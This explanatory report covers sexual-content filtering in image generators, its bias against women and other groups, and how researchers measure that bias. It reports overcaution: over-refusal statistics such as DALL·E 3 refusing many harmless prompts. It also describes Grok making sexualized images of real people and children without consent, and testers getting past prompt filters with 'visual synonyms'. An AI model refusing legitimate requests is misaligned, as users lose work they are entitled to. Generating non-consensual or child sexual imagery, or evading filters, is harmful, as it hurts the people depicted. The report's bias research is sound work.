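# How Filtering Sexual Content in Image Generators Changes Who and What They Depict

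## Where image generators filter sexual content, and why

A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Examples include OpenAI's DALL·E and Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone can download. Many developers try to keep sexual images out of the results by deleting sexual pictures from the training data, refusing some prompts, checking finished pictures before users see them, and sometimes altering a model after training. Researchers often call the unwanted material NSFW ("not safe for work"), a loose label that sometimes also covers violent or shocking images.

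All of these filters also catch harmless material. Software built to detect pornography can give a high score to a photograph of a swimmer or a painted nude, and such mistakes are more common with some subjects than others.

### From captioned photographs to a new picture

An image generator learns from captioned pictures, many of them from the web. In a 2022 account of how it prepared the data for DALL·E 2, OpenAI said it used hundreds of millions of such pictures. Suppose one of them is a holiday photograph of a woman in a swimsuit, captioned "woman reading on the beach".

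During training, software compresses the photograph into a smaller grid of numbers and mixes those numbers with random noise, like the static on an old television. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, a study of fast image generators, give the recipe that many recent models use. It is a weighted average:

noisy version = (1 − σ) × image + σ × noise

Here σ is the noise level, which runs from 0 (the clean photograph) to 1 (pure static). The model receives the noisy version and the caption, and must predict the direction from the static back to the photograph. After a huge number of these predictions, it has learned what usually appears in photographs captioned with the words "woman", "reading" and "beach", including how the women dress and pose.

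To generate an image, the program runs the same exercise starting from pure static. Given a prompt such as "a woman reading on a beach", the model predicts a direction, the program takes a small step that way, and the cycle repeats. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large takes 28 steps by default and FLUX Dev takes 50, while the newer fast models need between one and four. Some systems make each prediction twice, with and without the prompt, and exaggerate the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. After the last step, a decoder turns the numbers into pixels.

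An image generator stores what it learned from its training pictures only in its numerical settings, and it does not consult the pictures when it makes a new image. A developer who removes pictures before training therefore changes the images the model produces.

### The training data

The earliest of the four filtering points is the training-data filter, which removes images from the collection before the model learns from it. Developers use a nudity classifier, which most papers call an NSFW classifier, to score how likely each image is to be sexual, then delete every image that scores above a chosen threshold. If the holiday photograph scores 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 keeps it and a threshold of 0.3 removes it. Removing it leaves the model with one fewer example of what women reading on beaches look like.

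For DALL·E 2, OpenAI wrote a description of what counted as sexual, gathered a few hundred examples that fit it and a few hundred that didn't, and trained a classifier on them. Staff then labelled images that the classifier found difficult or had probably got wrong, and the company retrained it on the larger set. OpenAI built a second classifier, for graphic violence, in the same way.

A classifier makes mistakes at any threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both its recall, the share of sexual images it catches, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless images it wrongly flags. OpenAI chose high recall, reasoning that a developer can always teach a model more later but will find it much harder to make the model forget what it has learned. As a result, the sexual and violence filters together removed about 5% of the collection, and most of the removed images broke none of the company's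 rules.

When harmless images vastly outnumber sexual ones, even a fairly good filter can delete mostly harmless material. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that a later classifier had a recall of 88.1% and a false positive rate of 10.4% on one internal test. If that classifier ran on 10,000 images, 100 of them sexual, it would catch 88 of the sexual images and miss 12. It would also flag about 1,030 of the 9,900 harmless images, so more than nine in ten flagged images would be harmless. The 1% share of sexual images is an assumption, and error rates on everyday pictures may differ from those on a test set. It matters a great deal which harmless images a classifier flags, and the errors are not spread evenly over people and bodies.

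### The prompt

Once the model is in use, a prompt filter can stop a request before an image is generated. DALL·E 3 had several such filters. Users reached it through ChatGPT, a chatbot that could decline to pass on a request. A separate classifier scanned messages for violations of company policy, and blocklists caught particular words. ChatGPT also rewrote the prompts that got through, partly to add detail and partly to make them comply with the rules.

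The prompt "a woman reading on a beach" would pass most word-based filters, but adding "bikini" would get it blocked by any filter that lists that word. These filters can also miss content they are meant to block. OpenAI found that testers could get around them with what it called "visual synonyms", innocent words that describe something forbidden, such as "red liquid" in place of "blood".

### The finished picture

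An output check examines the image after the program draws it and before the user sees it. Many of these checks use CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one numerical space. OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures and their captions so that a photograph of a dog is placed close to the words "a photo of a dog" and far from "a bowl of soup". Distance in that space therefore measures similarity. A filter can compare an image's position with the positions of forbidden words, or use a small additional model trained to turn the position into a safety score.

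OpenAI took the second route for DALL·E 3. It first labelled images as unsafe if their prompts were suspicious. Many of these images were harmless, so OpenAI cleaned up the labels using an image-scoring service from Microsoft. The first version of the classifier caught 1.6% of a set of 64 difficult images, many of which had only a small offensive area. OpenAI then made training images by pasting a patch of a sexual picture into an innocent one. It also had the classifier score three overlapping crops of each image and keep the highest score. After these and other changes, the classifier caught 78.1% of the 64 images.

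Other checkers look for body parts. NudeNet, a detector popular in research, draws boxes around the parts it finds and gives each a confidence score. Ziv and Sharif used its default threshold of 0.2 and counted an image as unsafe if any box from a list of explicit categories passed it. A threshold that low misses fewer explicit images, but one mistaken box is enough to mark a whole image unsafe.

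A filter can replace a flagged picture instead of blocking it. DALL·E 3 could run the prompt again, using the classifier to steer each step of image generation away from whatever it had flagged. The user then received a different picture from the one the model would have produced without the filter.

### The model itself

The last option is concept erasure, which alters a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen subject, such as nudity, but still draws everything else. In one widely used method, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the model and compares its predictions with and without the word "nudity". The difference between them is roughly the direction that represents nudity. The developer then trains the working model to shift its predictions in the opposite direction when a prompt contains that word. This could also change how the model draws women and beaches, because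 "woman" and "beach" may lie partly in the same direction as "nudity".

Erasure and data filtering matter most for models that developers release for public download. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the prompt filter and the output check, but cannot as easily restore what erasure or data filtering removed. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can rely more on those two safeguards and can adjust them quickly.

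### The reasons for filtering

The most serious reason to filter sexual content is that image generators can be used to abuse real people. Around the start of 2026, users of X found that its chatbot Grok would undress people in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced between 29 December and 8 January. The New York Times (2026) reported that about 65% were sexualized and that 101 were sexualized images of children. Applying these shares to Grok's whole output of 4.6 million images, the group estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualized images, including more than 23,000 of children, according to its table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

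These estimates counted revealing clothing as well as nudity as "sexualized", and did not separate edited photographs of real people from invented figures. The group also used AI to help sort the images, so classifier errors affect the measurement of the harm too. The figure for children is based on only 101 images and could be off by about a fifth in either direction through chance alone, though even the lower end would be more than 18,000 images in eleven days.

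Governments reacted within days. By 6 January, the European Union had issued a condemnation and Britain's technology minister had demanded urgent action, Fortune (2026) reported. X announced restrictions the following week, according to Kapoor (2026) in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, but on 26 January reporters could still put real people into transparent bikinis, according to CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent*. Reuters found that Grok complied even when users said that the person had not consented, a finding repeated in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). By October, the British regulator, Ofcom, was deciding whether X had broken the law.

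The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, treats even wholly synthetic child sexual abuse material as a grave threat to children because it risks making sexual violence against them seem normal.

Developers also filter to protect users who didn't ask for sexual content. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes returned suggestive pictures for a prompt about a picnic in the park, or for "two men chasing a woman as she runs away". OpenAI saw this with all genders, but most clearly with women. By launch, OpenAI had added the steering technique, and the rate was 0.7% on a set of prompts chosen to provoke such pictures. Filters can wrongly remove harmless pictures of women, but women are also the people an unfiltered model most often sexualizes without being asked to.

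Companies also have a legal reason to filter. New European rules forbid AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The rules took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The maker of a general-purpose generator breaks the ban only if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The regulation's suggested safeguards include data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails and output controls, which closely match the filters described above.

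The European Union's ban, however, is much narrower than those filters. It does not cover nudes that show no identifiable person, artistic nudes that are not realistic, or medical uses the patient has agreed to. A nudity classifier cannot make these distinctions, because an image does not show whether the person in it exists or has consented. A cautious developer therefore has a reason to block far more than the law requires.

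### Three kinds of side effect

One of the three ways overblocking can show up is that a subject appears less often. If a training-data filter deletes more photographs of women than of men, a prompt that mentions neither, such as "a doctor", may produce fewer pictures of women than before. OpenAI saw this kind of shift in its own filtering experiment. Researchers detect it by counting who appears across many pictures from the same prompt.

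A subject may also come out worse, or simply different. A model that has learned from few bare torsos might draw them badly, and a steered or partly erased model might add clothes that the user did not ask for. Somebody has to judge the pictures, or build a test that does, because counting them will not reveal these changes.

A filter may also leave the user with no image at all. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a forbidden one. For example, a blocklist may reject a nurse's request for a diagram of a breast examination because it contains the word "breast". An output check can also block harmless requests, but less predictably. Each attempt starts from new random noise, so the same prompt may fail once and succeed a minute later. Over-refusal is measured as the share of harmless requests that fail.

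Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place. For instance, a developer could take "mastectomy" off a blocklist, and the model might still be unable to depict the scar accurately.

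## How a filter changes who appears, and how the change is measured

A training-data filter removes two kinds of image from any group of people: sexual ones, at a rate equal to its recall, and harmless ones, at a rate equal to its false positive rate. If s is the share of the group's images that are sexual, the total share that the filter removes is:

removed = s × recall + (1 − s) × false positive rate

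A filter with the same recall for every group can still remove a larger share of one group's images than another's. This can happen because a larger share of that group's images are sexual, because the classifier wrongly flags more of the group's harmless images, or both.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a collection holds 100,000 images of women and 100,000 of men. 5% of the images of women and 1% of the images of men are sexual. The classifier flags 95% of the sexual images, but it also flags 8% of the non-sexual images of women and 4% of the non-sexual images of men.

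The filter removes 4,750 sexual and 7,600 harmless images of women, which is 12.35% of the total. It removes 950 sexual and 3,960 harmless images of men, or 4.91%. That leaves 87,650 images of women and 95,090 of men, so women's share of the collection falls from 50% to about 48.0%. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each cause contributes:

| Invented case | Women's images removed | Men's images removed | Women's share afterwards |
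|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes at work | 12.35% | 4.91% | 48.0% |
| Equal false positive rates (4%) | 8.55% | 4.91% | 49.0% |
| Equal shares of sexual images (1%) | 8.87% | 4.91% | 48.9% |
| A classifier that makes no mistakes | 5.00% | 1.00% | 49.0% |

Better classifiers can fix only part of the problem. Even a perfect one leaves fewer women than men, because more of the women's images were sexual to begin with.

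Because most images are harmless, raising the false positive rate for women by one percentage point removes another 950 images, while raising recall by one point removes only 50 more.

A drop of two points is an average over every kind of picture, so the drop for some kinds may be much larger. If the filter removed 40% of the beach photographs of women and 10% of those of men, women's share of beach photographs would fall from 50% to 40%. The change would be much easier to see in the model's beach pictures than in its pictures of accountants.

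Under this formula, different causes can produce the same loss, so the number of images removed is not enough to identify the cause. The 12.35% loss in the example above could also come from a classifier with a 4% false positive rate and a group whose images are 9.2% sexual. A better classifier would be part of the remedy in the first case, while the second would mostly require a way to make up for images that the filter was right to remove.

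### Counting words and faces in the training data

The easiest way to measure the change is to count words in the captions before and after filtering, which doesn't require judging what anyone looks like. OpenAI did this for DALL·E 2 with words such as "parent", "woman" and "kid", and had results for the whole dataset in a few minutes.

The weakness of counting words in captions is that captions often leave out what the picture shows. Many come from alt text, the description that a website attaches to an image for people who can't see it. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, cite a survey of the million most popular home pages, in which 22.1% of images had no alt text. Website owners also write alt text to improve their search rankings. A photograph captioned "our new CEO" adds nothing to the count for "woman", even if it shows one. Other words are counted when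 they don't describe people. Hong and colleagues dropped "black" and "white" from their analysis because the words mostly described clothes. If captions mention "woman" more often for sexual pictures than for ordinary ones, filtering will also reduce the word's frequency more than it reduces the share of pictures that show women.

Researchers can instead use software to guess who is in the images. Hong and colleagues did this for a filter that keeps the 30% of images that best match their captions. That is a quality filter, but the method would be the same for a nudity filter. Among about 11,000 images with a single detected face, the software labelled 42.1% more as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. The share labelled female therefore fell from about 41% to 38%.

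The survival rates for men's and women's images differed by only 3.8 percentage points, about half the gap in the worked example, yet women's share of the images fell further because this filter removes most images. When only about a quarter of a group's images survive, a difference of a few points is proportionally large, so the ratio between the survival rates is more informative than the gap.

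Counts of the training data are a good but imperfect guide to what a model will draw. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, using a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. They took thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and worked out how often the images captioned with each word showed women. They then had two early versions of Stable Diffusion draw 100 pictures for each word. The share of women in the training images accounted for about 64% of the variation between words in the share of women in the generated pictures. The study did not compare filtered and unfiltered data, so it supports the link between data and pictures but does not measure the effect of filtering.

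### Testing the classifier on harmless pictures

A more direct test of the classifier is to show it only harmless photographs and compare how often it flags each group. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three classifiers this way on two sets of more than 11,000 photographs each. They also measured how often the classifiers made errors on 11,685 images without people.

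The result depends heavily on the photographs used in the test. For one of the classifiers, the gap between women and men was about four times as large on one set as on the other. The set with the larger gap came from an automated web crawl and may include some borderline pictures, each of which counts as a mistake. A rate measured on one test set therefore can't simply be used in the removal formula for a different collection.

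A gap between groups also doesn't prove that the classifier treats women and men differently in the same kind of picture. A classifier might flag 22% of swimwear photographs and 2% of all others, whoever is in them. If swimwear makes up 30% of the harmless photographs of women and 10% of those of men, its false positive rates will be 8% for women and 4% for men, as in the worked example. The filter still removes too many women, but to find out why, researchers would have to compare women and men in similar clothes and settings.

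Leu and colleagues measured false positive rates but not recall, because reliable collections of labelled sexual images are lacking and because downloading and keeping such images raises ethical problems. Recall has little influence on head counts when sexual images are rare, but leaving it out is a serious problem when judging a repair. A developer could reduce every false positive rate to zero by switching the classifier off, and would then get a perfect score on a test that used only harmless photographs.

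### Training one model with the filter and one without

The best evidence that a filter changed a model comes from training two models that differ only in the filter. OpenAI did this with two versions of GLIDE, one of its earlier image generators. If the filtered version produces fewer images of women, the filter is the likely cause, regardless of what the captions and classifier tests show.

Training involves random choices, so two models would differ a little even if trained on identical data. This makes chance the main rival to the filter as an explanation for any difference between models. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on collections with between 0% and 9.6% unsafe images. To check for chance, they repeated some of the training from a different random start, and the share of unsafe pictures the models produced changed by no more than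 0.4 percentage points. Without such a repeat, it is hard to know how much of a small difference the filter caused. These experiments are also small because training is expensive. The largest collections in *No Safe Dose* held about eight million images, compared with hundreds of millions for DALL·E 2.

Researchers who check only overall quality can miss damage from filtering, even with a good pair of filtered and unfiltered models. Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss from filtering on several standard scores. One of them, FID, compares the general statistics of thousands of generated pictures with those of real photographs. The fully filtered model scored 28.1 and the unfiltered one 27.9, where lower is better. None of these scores measures how often women or any other group appear. If one caption in a thousand concerned breastfeeding, about 30 of the 30,000 pictures generated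 for FID would show it, and the score would barely change even if all 30 were wrong.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) found something similar with a different filter. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, they removed pictures of children from two training collections to see whether this would stop models from producing abuse images. The models' overall quality score mostly did not change significantly. The researchers then used the filtered and unfiltered models to generate 50 pictures each of a "woman", a "mother" and a "playground", starting from the same random noise. On both collections, people judged the mothers from the filtered models to be older. On one collection, the filtered model was also worse at producing playgrounds, and its pictures of women looked more like paintings than photographs.

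Creţu and colleagues then tried filters with far fewer false positives. On the first collection, the new filter no longer made mothers significantly older or women significantly more like paintings. On the second, it still led to fewer playgrounds and more painting-like mothers than no filter. Their filter targeted children, so the same changes may not occur with nudity filters, but the experiment is a good reason to test related subjects one by one.

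Outsiders can rarely run such an experiment on a commercial generator. The training data for DALL·E and Google's Imagen is secret, so nobody outside the companies can count what a filter removed or train an unfiltered model for comparison. Public datasets can also lose images. LAION-400M is a list of web links, and Girrbach and colleagues found that about 9% of its images were no longer available by September 2022.

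Comparing an older version of a product with a newer one is a poor way to measure a filter's effect. Stable Diffusion's developers trained version 2 without images that had scored high for nudity, but they also changed other things, any of which could explain a difference between the two versions' images.

### Counting people in the generated pictures

A count of who appears for a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a lawyer", reflects everything that shaped the pictures, including the original data, the filter and any rewriting of the prompt. Measuring the filter's effect therefore requires an unfiltered model for comparison.

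Detecting a small change takes many pictures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of women from 50% to 48%, at the usual standard of statistical significance, a researcher would need almost 10,000 pictures from each of the two models being compared. With 100 pictures of one profession, chance alone will often move the measured share of women by five percentage points or more.

The score itself can also mislead. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a common score that divides the absolute difference between the numbers of men and women for each prompt by their total, then averages the results over all prompts. Zero means perfect balance. If a filter cut the number of women in a set of 20 nurses from 15 to 10, the score for that prompt would improve from 0.5 to 0, although a third of the women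 had gone. With 20 pictures per prompt, a generator that was equally likely to show a woman or a man in each picture would still score about 0.18 on average, by chance. Counting the women before and after filtering avoids both problems.

Measuring the change also requires deciding which pictures show women. Lyu and colleagues had two people label 6,000 generated pictures, and they could not settle on a gender for 12.48% of them, usually because the picture showed several people, nobody or no visible face. Automatic tools often assign one anyway. One tool designed to skip doubtful pictures discarded 80.9% of the clear ones and overstated one generator's bias by 26.95%. Tools that first checked for a face performed better.

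These labels record perceived gender, or how a person looks to the labeller. Most studies use only "male" and "female", which leaves out non-binary people. Girrbach and colleagues added "mixed" and "unclear" to keep doubtful cases visible, but their software still sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden. That matters for nudity filters, because a filter may change what the people in the pictures wear. Errors can also differ between groups. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) found that gender classifiers' accuracy varied more between racial groups for female faces than for male faces. The same study used a nudity classifier to measure how sexualized generated pictures were, but warned that such classifiers may flag women too readily. This bias can distort both a filter that relies on the classifier and the measurement of the filter's effects.

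Some groups are almost impossible to count this way. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked two AI models to identify attributes such as race, religion and sexual orientation in generated pictures. For sexual orientation and nationality, the models answered "neither" for at least 86% of the pictures from neutral prompts. A low count of gay couples could therefore mean that the generator seldom draws them, or only that their sexual orientation can't be identified from the pictures.

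### Changing one word of the prompt

Counting how many women appear isn't useful when the user asks for a woman and gets one, but how the generator shows her may still differ. To measure this, researchers compare images from two prompts that differ in a single word. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023), for example, replaces "person" with "woman" or "man" and compares which objects appear around them.

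*Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compared generated images of a man and a woman in the same job, starting each pair from the same random noise. Software then described the pose, gaze, clothes and activity without mentioning gender. The researchers fixed the list of features before comparing men with women, so that they could not choose features after seeing which ones differed. After they subtracted the differences that appeared when the prompt named no job, the men tended to be doing the work while the women posed for the camera.

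A test like this can detect a difference but not its cause, since the unfiltered photographs may have shown women posing as well. To isolate the filter's effect, researchers would have to run the same pairs on a filtered and an unfiltered model. Suppose the unfiltered model covered the shoulders of 50% of women and 55% of men, and the filtered model covered the shoulders of 70% of women and 60% of men. The percentage for women minus the percentage for men would have moved from −5 to +10 points, and the filter would account for that 15-point change.

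Pairs of prompts can also show when naming a group fails to restore it to the images. Dai and colleagues asked the generator Qwen-Image for "a woman mover helping with relocation" and got a man in every picture. From 4,705 candidate scenes, they chose 1,831 whose neutral version already leaned towards a stereotype, so their failure rates are higher than a random set of prompts would give.

Testers of a commercial system may not control the prompt that reaches the model, because the system may rewrite what they type. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) collects these rewritten prompts. Two requests that differ by one word may differ by whole sentences after rewriting, and those sentences may cause the difference between the pictures.

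### Counting the pictures that never arrive

Testers measuring over-refusal must first recognise refusals, which take different forms in different systems. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) counted as refusals error messages from some generators, apologetic text from another and blacked-out pictures from a third. DALL·E 3 refused 18.5% of their harmless prompts through its programming interface and 51.7% through its website, so a refusal rate for DALL·E 3 is hard to interpret without knowing which was tested. *UniSAFE* (2026) separates requests that the system blocks from those that the model itself declines in words, which helps developers identify which part to repair.

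The results depend just as much on the choice of prompts. Cheng and colleagues had a language model write harmless requests that sounded risky, and kept those that another AI model often refused. The resulting refusal rates are useful for comparing systems on difficult cases, but they don't measure how often systems refuse ordinary users' requests. The researchers also tested harmful prompts, because otherwise a generator that accepts everything would look best.

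Testers must also decide how many failed attempts count as a refusal. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* counts a DALL·E 3 prompt as refused only after 25. If each attempt had an independent 80% chance of failing, the prompt would still produce a picture within 25 attempts more than 99% of the time and count as accepted, even though a user who tried once would usually get nothing.

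Refusals also distort the other measurements, because researchers can examine only the pictures they receive. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of the neutral prompts in Dai and colleagues' test, mostly those about race, religion and professions, so its stereotype score is based on a different set of prompts from its competitors' scores. An output check can bias a head count in the same way. If a model draws 50 pictures of women and 50 of men, and the check blocks ten of the women and two of the men, the user receives 40 pictures of women and 48 of men. A researcher who counts only those 88 pictures would conclude that the model draws more men than women.

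## Which people and bodies nudity classifiers misjudge

A nudity classifier detects sexual content indirectly, through a feature that often accompanies it, such as bare skin, a particular body part or a general likeness to pornography. It misclassifies some harmless pictures that have the same feature, so which people it misjudges depends largely on the feature it uses.

### How classifiers reach a score

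Older nudity classifiers compare each pixel in a picture with a range of skin colours and label the picture nude if a high enough percentage of pixels falls within that range. *A Novel Nudity Detection Algorithm for Web and Mobile Application Development* (2020) points out that this method may label a close-up of a face nude because the picture is mostly skin. Some programs also check whether the skin-coloured areas form the shape of a body.

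Neural networks learn from examples instead. A developer collects pictures that people have labeled, for example, "safe", "sexy" or "nude", and training adjusts the network until its guesses match the labels. Nobody specifies which features the network should use, so if most of the people in the "nude" pictures are women, a woman's face or long hair may also raise a picture's nudity score.

Label definitions also vary between collections. Akyon and Temizel (2023), in *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification*, found that "sexy" covered bikinis, lingerie, cleavage and explicit nudity in one collection, but excluded explicit nudity in another. They tested a five-label checker from LAION, the organisation behind the LAION-400M collection, on both. On a scale from 0 to 1, where missing "sexy" pictures or wrongly flagging others lowers the score, the checker scored 0.62 in the first collection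 and 0.86 in the second. The pictures also differed, so the definitions may explain only part of the gap.

Some label lists treat women's clothing as a category of nudity. Sightengine's *Nudity Detection* describes an old version of the company's commercial detector that had five labels for partial nudity: women in bikinis, women in lingerie, cleavage, miniskirts or suggestive shorts, and bare-chested men.

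NudeNet, a detector that draws boxes around body parts, has separate labels for male and female chests, so it also has to classify a person's gender. *Selective Amnesia* (2023), which presents a method for making image generators forget a subject, reports that a manual check of NudeNet's results found male chests often labelled as female breasts. This error can cause an acceptable picture to be blocked. The moderation policy used in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), for example, counts visible female nipples as nudity but does not list male ones, so even a perfect detector applying that policy would block a topless woman and allow a topless man.

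Other filters rely on CLIP. A later LAION classifier adds a small trained network to it, while Stable Diffusion's safety checker measures how close each new picture is to every concept on a forbidden list:

similarity = (image · concept) / (length of image × length of concept)

Here "image" and "concept" are the lists of numbers that CLIP produces for each. The similarity is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the similarity to any concept passes a threshold, the program returns a black picture. Leu and colleagues counted 17 such concepts, while Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, counted 20, including "nude", "sex" and "porn".

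CLIP learned from captions on the web and may have absorbed how the web describes women. Howe, Caliskan and their co-authors (2022) repeated three psychology experiments on nine models like CLIP and found signs of sexual objectification. In one experiment, the models linked human qualities such as emotions less closely to pictures of objectified women. A nudity classifier built on CLIP could inherit this bias, but only tests of the classifier itself would show whether it does.

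### An audit of three classifiers

Leu and colleagues tested three widely used classifiers on harmless photographs. The first, NSFW-CNN, is a conventional neural network that scores each picture as "neutral", "drawings", "sexy", "hentai" (sexual anime) and "porn". The researchers counted a picture as flagged if its "porn" score exceeded 0.7. The second, LAION's classifier, puts a small network on top of CLIP. LAION trained it on about 242,000 images and offered it for filtering LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images. It gives a single score, and the researchers again set the threshold at 0.7. The third was the safety checker from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

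The photographs came from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), an automated crawl of the web, and MSCOCO, a research collection with labels for the objects in each picture. Human annotators had already recorded the perceived gender of the people shown. Leu and colleagues kept only photographs in which everyone had the same recorded gender, which left 4,037 of women and 7,069 of men from GCC, and 3,611 of women and 8,017 of men from MSCOCO.

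On the control set of 11,685 pictures without people, LAION's classifier made one mistake, NSFW-CNN made 10 and the Stable Diffusion checker made 131. All three flagged women more often than men on both sets of photographs:

| Classifier | Photographs | Women flagged | Men flagged | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | GCC | 1.25% | 0.21% | 1.04 |
| NSFW-CNN | MSCOCO | 0.83% | 0.24% | 0.59 |
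| LAION's classifier | GCC | 18.53% | 0.66% | 17.87 |
| LAION's classifier | MSCOCO | 5.12% | 0.80% | 4.32 |
| Stable Diffusion checker | GCC | 5.54% | 4.11% | 1.43 |
| Stable Diffusion checker | MSCOCO | 1.25% | 1.24% | 0.01 |

In GCC photographs, LAION's classifier flagged women 28 times as often as men. Filtering the collection with this classifier would reduce women's share from 36% to 32%. The Stable Diffusion checker would leave the share at 36%, and on MSCOCO it flagged women and men at almost the same rate.

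LAION's classifier and the Stable Diffusion checker use the same type of CLIP model to process images, so CLIP alone cannot explain the large gap. More likely causes are the small network that LAION added, its training images and labels, or the threshold. Leu and colleagues tested only one threshold for each classifier. A higher threshold for LAION's classifier would have flagged fewer women, but the results don't show how much of the gap would have remained or how many sexual pictures the classifier would have missed.

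NSFW-CNN's low rates may also be partly due to how the researchers counted. A photograph of a woman in a bikini could pass because it scored high for "sexy" but low for "porn". A developer who also removed the "sexy" pictures would probably lose more photographs of women.

The Stable Diffusion checker normally examines generated pictures, but the audit tested it on photographs. Qu and colleagues found that differences in quality, style and layout between the two make some classifiers, including NudeNet, less accurate. The checker's error rates and the gap could therefore be larger or smaller on Stable Diffusion's own pictures than in the table.

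### Skin tone and age

All three classifiers flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. On GCC, the rates were 8.4% and 1.9% for LAION's classifier, 5.2% and 1.6% for the Stable Diffusion checker, and 0.7% and 0.1% for NSFW-CNN. On MSCOCO, the gaps were in the same direction but much smaller, between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points.

Leu and colleagues advise caution because the collections held about eight times as many photographs of lighter-skinned people as of darker-skinned people. For NSFW-CNN, the 0.1% on GCC is a single photograph. LAION's classifier flagged about 20 of the 1,048 photographs of darker-skinned people, so its gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

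The two groups may also have differed in gender or clothing. If more of the lighter-skinned people were women, some of the gender gap would show up as a skin-tone gap. Gender alone would explain the whole difference with LAION's classifier only if women appeared in roughly 43% of the photographs of lighter-skinned people and 7% of those of darker-skinned people. So large a gap seems unlikely, but dress, pose or setting could also have contributed, and the audit did not control for these differences.

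Only GCC had labels for age:

| Classifier | 0–14 years | 15–29 years | 30–64 years | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LAION's classifier | 1.2% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 9.1% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 5.8% |

In the paper's table, NSFW-CNN and the Stable Diffusion checker flagged children more often than any other age group, while LAION's classifier flagged children less often than it flagged adults under 65. The paper's text instead lists NSFW-CNN and LAION's classifier as the two that flagged children most often. The data included only 745 photographs of children and 223 of people over 64, so NSFW-CNN's 1.1% rate for children represents eight photographs.

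Many of the flagged children were babies who were naked or wearing only a nappy. A developer may reasonably accept more mistakes on such pictures, because missing an abuse image is much worse than losing a harmless picture of a baby. The 12.3% rate for teenagers and young adults is harder to justify on those grounds, unless the photographs were more revealing than the annotations suggest.

### Faces, food and bare skin

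Leu and colleagues made heat maps to show which parts of a picture contributed most to a classifier's score. For the two CLIP-based classifiers, they repeatedly hid random parts of the picture and recorded how the score changed. If hiding the face lowered the score sharply, the map highlighted the face.

Nearly every map for LAION's classifier centred on a face, even when the picture was fairly revealing. In one photograph, the map centred on a woman's face although the man beside her had much more bare skin. The maps for NSFW-CNN also highlighted women's faces, as did those for the Stable Diffusion checker, though less strongly. The classifiers flagged few men, and many of those had features that people associate with femininity.

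Food caused errors too. The Stable Diffusion checker flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts, presumably because their shapes resemble something on its list of concepts. For doughnuts, the heatmap highlighted the hole. NSFW-CNN often flagged people eating, especially women. It may have associated open mouths with sex or reacted to the amount of skin in a close-up.

The heat maps suggest that some of the bias is a response to women themselves, not only to their clothes, but this evidence is weaker than the error rates. The paper shows selected examples and does not count how many maps centred on a face. A heat map also shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not why. A stronger test would change only the face and keep the body, clothes and background the same.

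The gender gap seen in photographs also appears in artworks. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024), two of the three classifiers were significantly more likely to flag artworks showing women than those showing men.

### The Guardian's tests of commercial tools

For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), two journalists tested image classifiers that Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell to other companies. They used hundreds of photographs of men and women in underwear, exercising or having medical tests that involved partial nudity, and concluded that the tools rated women as more sexually suggestive than men in comparable pictures.

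In one comparison, Microsoft's tool scored a photograph of two women in underwear at 96% for "raciness", the industry's word for sexual suggestiveness, and a photograph of two men in underwear at 14%.

One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, then tested how clothing affected his own score. Bare-chested and in long trousers, he scored below 22% for raciness on Microsoft's tool. The score rose to 97% when he put on a bra, and reached 99% when someone held the bra next to him. Since the person was the same, the bra must have caused most of the rise. This was a test of one man and one garment, but it shows how a classifier can give women higher raciness scores because of their ordinary clothes, without relying on their faces.

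The tools also misjudged a US National Cancer Institute photograph demonstrating a clinical breast examination. Google's tool gave it the highest possible rating for raciness, Microsoft's classified it as "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence, and Amazon's labelled it "explicit nudity".

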